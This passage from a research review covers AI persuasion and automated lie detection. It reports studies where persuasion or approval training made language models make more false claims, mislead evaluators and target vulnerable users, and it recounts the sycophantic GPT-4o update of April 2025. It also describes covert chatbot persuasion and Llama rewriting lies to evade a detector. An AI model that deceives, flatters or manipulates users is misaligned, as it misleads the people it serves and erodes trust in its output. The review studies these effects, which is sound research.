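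Developers' own training seems to matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. That gain exceeds both what they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing and what their reward model added to any system. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive through general improvements, perhaps without intending to, so a forecast based only on deliberate persuasion training would leave out important progress.

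Size matters even less when the AI sends only one message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and others had 24 models write messages on American political issues. The largest were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Much of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject, and once a model can do both, extra size can't improve them much. In a conversation, a capable model can do more, such as answer an objection it has not met before. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points in conversation and by 6.9 with a single 200-word message.

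Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instruction, training and tailoring. They used a statistical model to predict, from how the AI had been set up, which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1. The commercial models in the 2026 contests, which were newer and followed the instruction to use facts, moved people by 12.9 points without a reward model. The two sets of experiments used different issues, so the figures aren't a fair test of progress, but they don't suggest that persuasion improved sharply in the intervening year.

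### The cost in accuracy

Training that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

With the reward model, the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation, which hardly improved persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy much more than the reward model did. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, versus the usual 16%.

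False claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly, rather than a reason the AI persuades people. When the researchers told the large Llama to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same.

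This fits the 2026 finding that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners usually can't check a claim during a conversation, so a false one may persuade them about as well as a true one. Rewarding a system only for changing opinions would then encourage it to make more claims but do little to keep them accurate. A developer could also reward accuracy, but the experiments don't show how much less persuasive the system would be.

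### Practice on simulated buyers and voters

Most other researchers have trained persuaders on simulated listeners, which cost less than human ones and don't get tired. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small models from the Llama and Qwen families write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the characters would think of each version.

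The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% means the simulated audience had no preference between the trained model and the original. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
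| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model's pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, though the original product description didn't mention the material. Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The gains in persuasion were modest, however, and had no consistent relationship to the changes in honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without becoming noticeably more popular, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

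The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first method produced the 6.3% figure and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the second produced the 14% rise. The sales figure is based on a 56.3% win rate among simulated shoppers, who made no actual purchases.

El and Zou tested one of the six results on real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the Llama trained with the second method and one by the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, nearly the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. This is evidence that practice on simulated people can carry over to real ones. But the test covered an easy case, since participants read one short text about an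 unfamiliar product and had nothing at stake in their answer. Voters with settled views may be much harder to simulate.

### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

Researchers have since trained models to hold whole conversations with simulated listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each listener a hidden reason to resist, such as a dislike of being pressured or a belief tied to its identity. They instructed the listener to become more resistant if the persuader repeated an argument or pushed too hard.

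Their method gives the persuader more to learn from than a single score for a long conversation. After every reply, the program copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is now more open to the proposal. The program then deletes the copy so the questions don't affect the rest of the conversation. The persuader earns a reward for each rise in the listener's probability of answering yes, and for the final decision.

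A small Qwen model trained in this way won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best untrained model, from a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%, and the best version trained without the repeated questions reached 35.8%. The training settings imply about 14,400 practice conversations, a quarter of the number used for the 2025 reward model, and no listeners had to be paid. Rich feedback can therefore build skill at this game quickly.

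The main findings Liu and colleagues list all concern simulated listeners. They report that the skill carried over to listeners played by models not used in training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found the same with an even smaller Llama model. Training it against one model also improved its results against two others, but it remained less persuasive than leading models.

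A persuader that also succeeds against a second model has learned more than the quirks of the first. But models may share quirks that people lack, and Chen and colleagues found that models judge persuasive replies differently from people. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists other weaknesses of simulated users, including bias, gradual drift in their behaviour and sensitivity to the wording of their instructions.

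Moore and colleagues try to make a simulated listener's changes of mind less arbitrary. Their simulator breaks each message into claims, uses a probability model to update the listener's beliefs, and only then has a language model write the reply. The listener could still have the wrong beliefs or update them too readily, so it needs to be compared with real people to establish how useful it is.

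A developer could also use the reward model from the 2025 experiments to score millions of practice conversations, since it is in effect a simulated listener trained on real people's opinion changes. This would be riskier than choosing among 12 ordinary replies, because over millions of attempts a persuader could drift towards unusual replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The developer could only notice this by continuing to test the persuader on people. Regular human tests would still cost far less than paying people to take part in all the practice.

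### Training for approval

In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that training a model to win people's approval could teach it to deceive them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on models that answered questions and wrote programs. Training on an imperfect measure of human approval taught the models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were right.

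The researchers then repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers and working programs. The models became more accurate, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. Changing the reward changed which skill the models acquired, which is unusually clear evidence that persuasive skill depends on the kind of feedback as well as the amount.

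Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Someone reading a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

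Later work by El and Zou suggests that the harm is common but uneven, and can be small in absolute terms. Rewarding measured opinion change instead of approval doesn't solve the problem, since training with the 2025 reward model also reduced accuracy. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

The targeting result is harder to compare with evidence from real people. Telling a model about its listener added an average of only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. This could mean that people offer little for a manipulator to exploit, or that tailoring moved 2% of listeners by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the rest. Both would produce the same average, so a developer would also have to check whether a few listeners moved much further than the others.

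## Tests of AI systems as lie detectors

Most of the AI systems that researchers have tested as lie detectors learned from few or no statements reliably labeled as honest or deceptive. Asking speakers whether they lied does not reliably produce these labels, because a liar may deny it. A developer training an AI persuader, by contrast, can ask listeners what they think.

### Asking a general-purpose model who is lying

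*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people in recordings were lying. Its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends, although it judged 71.7% of them truthful. In interviews about cheating, it instead judged more than three-quarters of people to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, an average of about 53%.

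A model that calls people liars this often does very badly when most people are honest. On interviews that people judge with more than 70% accuracy, the model got only 15.9% right when the share of liars was realistic. Results differed between video and sound alone, but Higley reports that the model was generally much less accurate than people. Telling it to answer as an FBI agent or as a student made no meaningful difference.

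*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) later tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test used 700 written statements and transcripts, including hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends and denials of cheating. Every prompt described one of seven theories of lying, and half the prompts added passages from research papers on that theory. The models were right 54.6% of the time, and the extra passages didn't help.

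Even 54.6% overstates how well the models did, because 416 of the 700 statements were true and a judge who believed every statement would have scored 59.4%. The table covers four of the seven theories and corrects for this imbalance by averaging the share of truths and the share of lies that the models got right.

| Theory in the prompt | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
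| Honest accounts contain more details and complications | 54.8% | 64.6% | 59.7% |
| Honest people give details that someone could check | 39.4% | 78.3% | 58.9% |
| Liars' emotions leak out through their faces and behaviour | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Most people are honest, and others believe them by default | 88.7% | 12.8% | 50.8% |

Markowitz and Levine conclude that the choice of theory changed how often the models accused people of lying but had little effect on accuracy. The averages only partly support this, because accuracy was higher with the two theories about the content of a statement than with the other five, which all gave results close to 50%. Much of that advantage came from the hotel reviews. When the prompt described the theory about detail but didn't include the research passages, the models judged 71% of the reviews correctly but only 52% of the opinions about friends.

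More capable models are usually more persuasive, even without special training. There is less evidence that lie detection improves in the same way. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that models judged 67% to 99% of statements to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models that reason before answering judged statements true less often than other models but still more often than people, and that several of them were poor at catching lies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models in the 2026 study, so general ability may help somewhat. But none of the four was among the strongest models available by late 2026, and none had special training for the task.

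### Training on labelled statements

Programs trained on statements labelled true or false do much better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 such programs, tested on written or transcribed statements from 97 datasets. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. If only 5% were lies, about 13% of the statements a program flagged as lies would be lies, compared with 6% of those flagged by an average person.

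People also do worse than programs on the same material. One study in Loconte's doctoral dissertation, *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (2026), compared untrained and expert judges with trained programs. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's results. Untrained judges got 54.7% right and experts 59.4%. A program using features suggested by theories of lying got 69.4%, and one that found its own features in the data got 77.3%.

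Researchers usually test these programs on statements from the same dataset the programs learned from. In the 2026 meta-analysis, accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower when the test used a different dataset (76.4% instead of 81.1%, after adjusting for other differences between studies). Only 24% of the programs in the wider review had been given this harder test. The average drop was modest, but some programs could no longer detect lies at all. For example, a program that had learned to detect false opinions failed to detect false statements about what people intended to do.

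The most widely reused collection, used in about a quarter of all the research reports, shows how this can happen. It combines genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers. A program can score well by learning how travellers write differently from paid workers. It will keep scoring well on new reviews from the same two sources, but it may be useless for catching a real guest who lies about the food. Training it on more reviews from those sources would not fix this. The students who learned to judge interviews about cheating but then failed on interviews about a robbery had a similar problem.

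More sophisticated programs have brought little improvement. Language models that researchers fine-tuned for the task were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical programs, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, were 1.2 points less accurate. This comparison is weak evidence about the newest large language models, because only 12 of its reports used large language models and the search for studies ended in March 2025.

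### Faces and voices

The highest accuracy claims are for programs that analyse faces and voices. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio et al., 2023) found reported accuracies from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%.

*Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* (Mambreyan and Punskaya, 2022) showed that high accuracy figures can be meaningless. Some studies had reported up to 99% accuracy on a set of 121 courtroom videos. Women lied more often than men in these videos, so Mambreyan and Punskaya built a program that guessed each speaker's sex and labeled every woman a liar and every man honest. It did about as well as leading lie detectors. On recordings without this bias, the leading detectors did no better than chance.

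Competitions now test programs on recordings from a source that wasn't in their training data. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of one with 18 teams. The winning program, which scored 71.35%, measured facial movements and emotions, described them in words, and used a language model to interpret the description. The runner-up scored 57.62%, but its F1 score was 7.69%. F1 is close to zero when a program almost never identifies one of the two classes correctly, so the runner-up had evidently given nearly every clip the same verdict.

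*Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) reports that its entry in the previous year's competition scored 63.37% in the first stage and 60.43% in the second. The 2026 winner may therefore be a real advance. But the best of 18 entries was probably somewhat lucky, and its lead over the others is so large that another team should repeat the result on different recordings before anyone relies on it.

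### Where the labels come from

Researchers need to know who was lying and want the lies to matter to the people telling them, but they rarely get both. The table lists some of the main video collections, including one that Huang, Zhu and colleagues assembled from four countries' versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth* (*DecepGPT*, 2026).

| Collection | Clips | Speakers | How researchers decided who was lying |
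|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | Volunteers described pictures and chose whether to lie |
| MU3D | 320 | 80 | Volunteers described people they liked or disliked, truthfully or falsely |
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | Verdicts and exonerations |
| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | A comedy game show revealed the answer |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | A game show revealed who really had the job they all claimed |

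The laboratory volunteers had little to lose if they were caught lying. Defendants could go to prison, but a guilty verdict shows only that the court didn't believe them. A dataset labelled by verdicts in 1990 would have wrongly marked the Central Park Five as liars for saying that the police had coerced them. A program trained on verdicts may therefore learn what juries find unconvincing rather than how to detect lies.

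The courtroom videos also include people the Innocence Project helped clear, all labelled truthful. A program could learn to label anyone who talks about wrongful imprisonment as truthful. In an earlier study that Markowitz and Levine describe, GPT-4o got nearly 80% right on transcripts of these trials but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Some of the trials, such as Jodi Arias's, are famous, so the model may have recognised the case rather than detected the lie.

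Written statements have similar problems. In the 2026 review, only 12% of reports used tasks in which researchers could verify each statement, such as describing an object or a video. In another 38%, researchers assumed that volunteers had lied or told the truth as instructed, although people often mix true memories into invented stories. In 26%, researchers inferred the labels from other evidence, sometimes from people's impressions of who was lying. A program trained on those impressions will copy the errors of people, who detect lies barely better than chance.

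Bad labels also make it hard to measure progress. If 20% of the labels in a test are wrong at random, a perfect detector will score only 80%, and one that is right 75% of the time will score 65%. In training, random errors do less harm than juries' errors, because the same things may mislead one jury after another.

### How far more data could help

Some of these collections are far too small to reveal weak cues. The courtroom videos contain 61 lies and 60 truths, which is enough to reliably detect only cues that differ by about 0.5 SD or more between liars and honest people. The strongest cue in the earlier table, the amount of detail, differed by 0.30 SD. Detecting a difference that size takes about 175 lies and 175 truths, and detecting one of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 of each.

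How much they would help depends on how many cues there are to find. The combined strength of independent cues is the square root of the sum of their squared strengths. Combining amount of detail, vocal pitch and fidgeting gives √(0.30² + 0.21² + 0.16²), or 0.40 SD, which is enough for an accuracy of 58%. An accuracy of 74.4% takes about 1.3 SD, or 19 independent cues as strong as amount of detail. Shortcuts like the one in the hotel reviews probably explain part of the 74.4%, though language may also contain many weak cues that only a program can count.

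Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, since experts who score statements by hand reach about 70% with quite different methods. An average across thousands of programs can't establish a ceiling, because some of them did better. Newer techniques haven't raised the average, which is better evidence that something other than the technique limits accuracy.

One proposal is to pool data across languages and kinds of lie, then train one large model on all of it. This would make shortcuts harder to learn, because a difference between travellers and paid workers doesn't help a model judge a police interview. But if some cues indicate lying in one situation and honesty in another, the model would have to recognise the situation as well as the cue. That would take many more examples, and the model might still fail in situations missing from the data.

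### Checking claims and asking questions

Markowitz and Levine point out that their test, like most such tests, excluded evidence and confessions, the two best ways to detect deception. A hotel booking site, for example, can look up whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel, without needing any cue to lying.

AI systems are already fairly good at checking public claims. In the persuasion experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did. A similar system with access to bookings, phone records or accounts could check far more of a person's story than a detective has time for. But a false statement may be an honest mistake, and many lies are about feelings, intentions or private conversations that left no record.

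Better questions can help when there is no record to consult. According to the 2026 review, lie-detection accuracy is 71% in interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, compared with 56% in standard interviews. People conducted those interviews, but an AI system could ask the same questions. It could also use the strategic method described earlier, in which the interviewer holds back evidence until the suspect has given an account. It could read the whole case file and notice if the suspect contradicted something they said an hour earlier.

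An AI interviewer could also learn by varying its questions at random and comparing the results, which few detectives can do. By the usual sample-size formula, it would take about 290 interviews with each approach to reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 80% accuracy. An AI could easily conduct all 580 interviews, but it would be hard to find out who had lied in each one. AI suspects, like those that Li and colleagues used to train people, could provide unlimited practice with perfect labels. But the interviewer might then learn how language models lie when instructed to, which could differ from how people lie. A fair test would randomly assign real people to lie or tell the truth and give an AI interviewer and a trained human the same evidence to use.

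### Lies rewritten by AI

Liars can use AI too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a program that told true personal stories from invented ones with 78% accuracy. They then chose statements it had classified correctly and with high confidence, and had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite them to try to reverse the classification while keeping the meaning. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the program's classification after every one.

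| Successful rewrites | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that then passed as true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Truths that then looked like lies | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama's rewriting apparently made almost any statement look true, even when the aim was to make it look false. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama made generic changes that signal truth, whereas people deliberately used cues to deception. Llama could see the detector's verdict, which a liar normally couldn't, but it reached its best result on lies after only 2.4 attempts on average.

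The rewriting did not remove every difference between truths and lies. In random pairs of one rewritten truth and one rewritten lie, the program rated the truth as more likely to be true 77% of the time. A stricter threshold might therefore catch some of the lies again, as might training the program on rewritten statements. But the test used statements that were easy for the program to classify before they were rewritten, so it would probably do worse on ordinary ones. Insurers have the added problem that honest customers also use AI to improve their writing. Checking facts, such as whether a hospital has a record of a claimed operation, is less vulnerable because rewriting a claim doesn't change the records.

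### What people do with an AI verdict

Most people are reluctant to call someone a liar, but an AI verdict can make them more willing to do so. Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* describes a 2024 experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues. The researchers asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a program that could tell the true statements from the false ones with 66% accuracy. More than 2,000 other people then judged the statements.

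People without the program called only 19% of statements false, although they knew that half were, and they were right 46% of the time. People who always saw the program's verdict first called more than a third of statements false. When others could choose whether to see the verdict, only about a third did, but when the verdict was "false", 84% of them called the statement false too.

Half the statements in this experiment were false, so it was not a mistake to make more accusations. It would be a mistake at an airport or an asylum office if few people there lie, because most of the program's accusations would then be against honest people. Köbis worries that people could use the program to avoid responsibility for accusing someone.

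The 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave 373 people verdicts from an imaginary AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. People moved away from its accusations of lying more than from its verdicts of honesty, and moved furthest when it was most confident. The effect of confidence may partly come from the rating scale, which ran from certain lie to certain truth. When the AI's rating is near one end, almost any other answer is closer to the middle, so even someone who ignored the AI would seem to reject its confident verdicts. The scale can't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of honesty.

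The two experiments are compatible, because an AI verdict can make people accuse more often than they would alone but less often than the AI advises. In the 2025 experiment, departing from the AI's advice lowered accuracy. People using the better AI rated a random truth as more truthful than a random lie 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues cite, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

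These results weaken the case for relying on a human reviewer to catch a lie detector's mistakes. The reviewers in these studies read the same statements as the program, and people judge such statements less accurately than a well-trained program does. A reviewer is more likely to help if she has evidence the program didn't have, such as a travel record or the answer to a follow-up question.

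## What deployed systems can learn from their users

Researchers had to recruit every listener in the persuasion experiments. A company with a popular chatbot already has a vast number of users and can train on many of their conversations. What its models could learn about persuasion depends on whether the records show that anyone's opinion or behaviour changed.

### How many conversations there are

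ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months (quoted in Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). At the 2025 rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time.

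If a typical conversation contains ten user messages, then even in 2025 ChatGPT held as many conversations in about 20 seconds as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model. If each conversation lasts ten minutes, about 1.7 million were under way at any moment, more than the million simultaneous conversations in the 2023 forecast. But people mostly use chatbots for information or practical help, and fixing a spreadsheet formula gives the model little practice at persuasion.

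### Ratings, choices and continued use

OpenAI tests a promising new model by giving it to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing model. In these tests, the company looks at data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). When OpenAI decides what to reward in training, it also considers whether users like an answer, along with whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe.

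The table compares these signals with two others that a company could collect.

| Signal | What it mainly measures | How it can mislead someone studying persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval | A user may like a reply because it repeats what she already thinks |
| Choice between two answers | Approval | A user may prefer the clearer answer and believe neither |
| Continued use | Engagement | A user may leave because the first answer solved his problem |
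| Purchase | Behaviour | A user may have planned to buy the product anyway |
| Opinion before and after, with a control group | Persuasion | The effect may fade within weeks |

The choice between two answers is the best designed of the three signals OpenAI names, because the same person judges both answers to the same question. This cancels out the differences between users that make most persuasion data noisy. But because the user has read both answers, we can't tell how either one alone would have affected her opinion.

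People can also find an adviser convincing without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones. The AI advisers also shared more facts and gave their opinions more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

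Cheung's result may differ from that of the charity experiment, in which Claude raised far more than professional canvassers did, because Claude was trying to raise money there. An adviser may recommend giving less to one person and more to another, which would leave the average unchanged. Cheung's result shows that a company could train a model to seem more convincing and raise its ratings without changing how much people give, but it doesn't show that AI can't affect donations.

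### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake with user ratings shows what a model can learn from them. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, about one every two months. For the next one, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory of past chats, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

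OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A modest change in the balance between two signals can change which reply training encourages. Suppose a flattering reply scores two points lower than an honest one on the main signal but three points higher on approval. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the flattering reply scores half a point lower overall, but if the two count equally, it scores a point higher.

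The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, internal signals and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring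 the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's trial with users was a controlled comparison of the two models, but it used a measure that favoured flattery. A larger trial using the same measure would not have corrected the mistake.

This is good evidence that user ratings can change a model's social behaviour within a single update. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The laboratory experiments that trained models for approval support the conclusion that ratings were at least partly responsible. Flattery is probably easy to learn, because a model has already read a great deal of it and training only has to make it more frequent. A model might rarely produce a better way of persuading a hostile voter, so training might have less to build on.

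OpenAI also did not measure whether the new model changed what people believed. A model that agrees with everyone could influence people by making them surer of views they already hold, but it would be poor at winning over opponents. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

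Even without training on opinion changes, a chatbot might influence people through months of ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation with an AI.

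| | Effect on attitudes | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The 21 points are not comparable with the 12.9 points by which AI moved opinions in the British experiments, because the 12.9 is an average movement on a scale from 0 to 100, while the 21 refers to a question with two possible answers.

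The experiment is consistent with a covert effect of zero or of around 0.1 SD, but not with one close to the effect of an open conversation. This assumes the three groups were of equal size, which would make the typical random error in a comparison between two of them about 0.04 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views.

The small average could mean that covert arguments are weak, or that users seldom gave the chatbot an opening. If one user in ten raised the policy, and the covert arguments moved those users as much as an open conversation would, the average across all users would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what the researchers found. If the problem was too few openings, a developer could make the chatbot bring up the subject more often, though users would then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger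 to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for ordinary chatbots, but it applies less to a campaign that contacts voters itself, or to people who ask an AI how to vote.

With an effect this small, a system can learn very little from ordinary chats about which arguments work. If one tactic is a fifth more effective than another, the difference in open conversations is 0.072 SD, and by the earlier formula, detecting it takes about 3,000 people per tactic. In covert argument over eight weeks, the difference is 0.0068 SD, and detecting it takes about 340,000 people per tactic.

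ChatGPT has enough users for this kind of learning, since 680,000 people are less than 0.1% of them. But OpenAI would have to assign the tactics at random, ask all those people for their opinions and wait eight weeks for each comparison. A developer who wanted a more persuasive model would do much better to pay a few thousand volunteers to have openly persuasive conversations.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use AI systems that out-persuade experts in studies, so we should be able to see the results if this skill carried over to real life. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects but a much weaker one against small effects, because nobody could detect a one-point shift in an election result without knowing how people would have voted otherwise.

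### Sales, donations and debts

Businesses that use AI to sell, raise money or collect debts have a record of who paid, which ordinary chatbots lack. These businesses therefore seem to be good places for a system to improve with use. The charity experiment is the clearest example here of a recorded outcome, but it wasn't designed to test whether the AI improved. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train Claude on the donations, so its lead over the canvassers shows only how well it could raise money without that training.

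A charity could also train its system on the results of its conversations with donors. Donations in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 43 pence, so the charity would need roughly 1,160 conversations with each of two approaches to detect a difference of five pence reliably. To test whether the training helped, it could train one copy of the system, leave another unchanged, and randomly assign new donors to the two copies. Comparing this year's donations with last year's would be much less informative, because a disaster in the news can raise donations whatever the system says.

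Sales records can be just as misleading unless the seller chooses at random which customers can use the system. Suppose 8% of visitors who chat with a shop's AI system buy something, compared with 3% of those who don't. Some of that gap may exist because people who open a chat are already keener to buy. If the shop switches the chat off for a random half of the visitors who try to open it, and 7.5% of them buy anyway, the system adds only half a percentage point.

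Debt collection has a similar problem with timing. A system that sends messages the day before payday will collect more than one that sends them the day after, even if neither message persuades anyone. Training the system on these records would teach it when people have money, which is useful to the collector but isn't skill at persuasion.

A company can sometimes learn which replies sell more without a comparison group that doesn't talk to the AI. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two customers who ask nearly the same question may get different replies for reasons unrelated to the customers. The company can then compare sales after each reply over many conversations. This partly answers the sceptic's objection that a model learning from online arguments can't tell what causes a change of mind. The company would still need a comparison group to learn whether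 either reply is better than none.

Detecting small improvements would also take many conversations. If 5% of customers normally buy, detecting a rise to 5.5% takes about 30,000 conversations with each version of the system. A shop with 1,000 chats a day would need about two months, while a large online retailer might need an afternoon.

OpenAI may have access to some outcomes of this kind through advertising. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying a report by The Verge, says that ChatGPT carries sponsored links and that OpenAI announced in October it would add pictures of sponsored goods. Fry told reporters that advertising had not harmed the product or how people use it, a claim about engagement. If OpenAI linked conversations to later purchases, it would have a much better measure of influence on behaviour than a thumbs-up. But a model might learn only a narrow skill from that data.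 Knowing how to present headphones to someone already shopping for them may be little help in changing a voter's mind about immigration.

Fraudsters get the clearest feedback, because the victim either sends the money or doesn't. A criminal group running an AI system could collect these results without anyone's consent and vary its messages as freely as any researcher. It would probably have far fewer conversations than a large chatbot company, but it would learn the outcome of each one.

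Organisations trying to catch fraud have a harder time learning which cases were fraudulent. A bank may find out about a fraudulent payment when a customer disputes it, but some victims never notice or are too embarrassed to complain, and some customers dispute payments they really made. An insurer that investigates only suspicious claims, like the customs officer who searched only nervous travellers, doesn't find out what it missed. Ordinary chats are even less useful for learning to detect lies. A user can invent a story about a neighbour, get helpful advice and leave a thumbs-up, and nothing in the record shows that the story was false.

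### Limits on using the conversations

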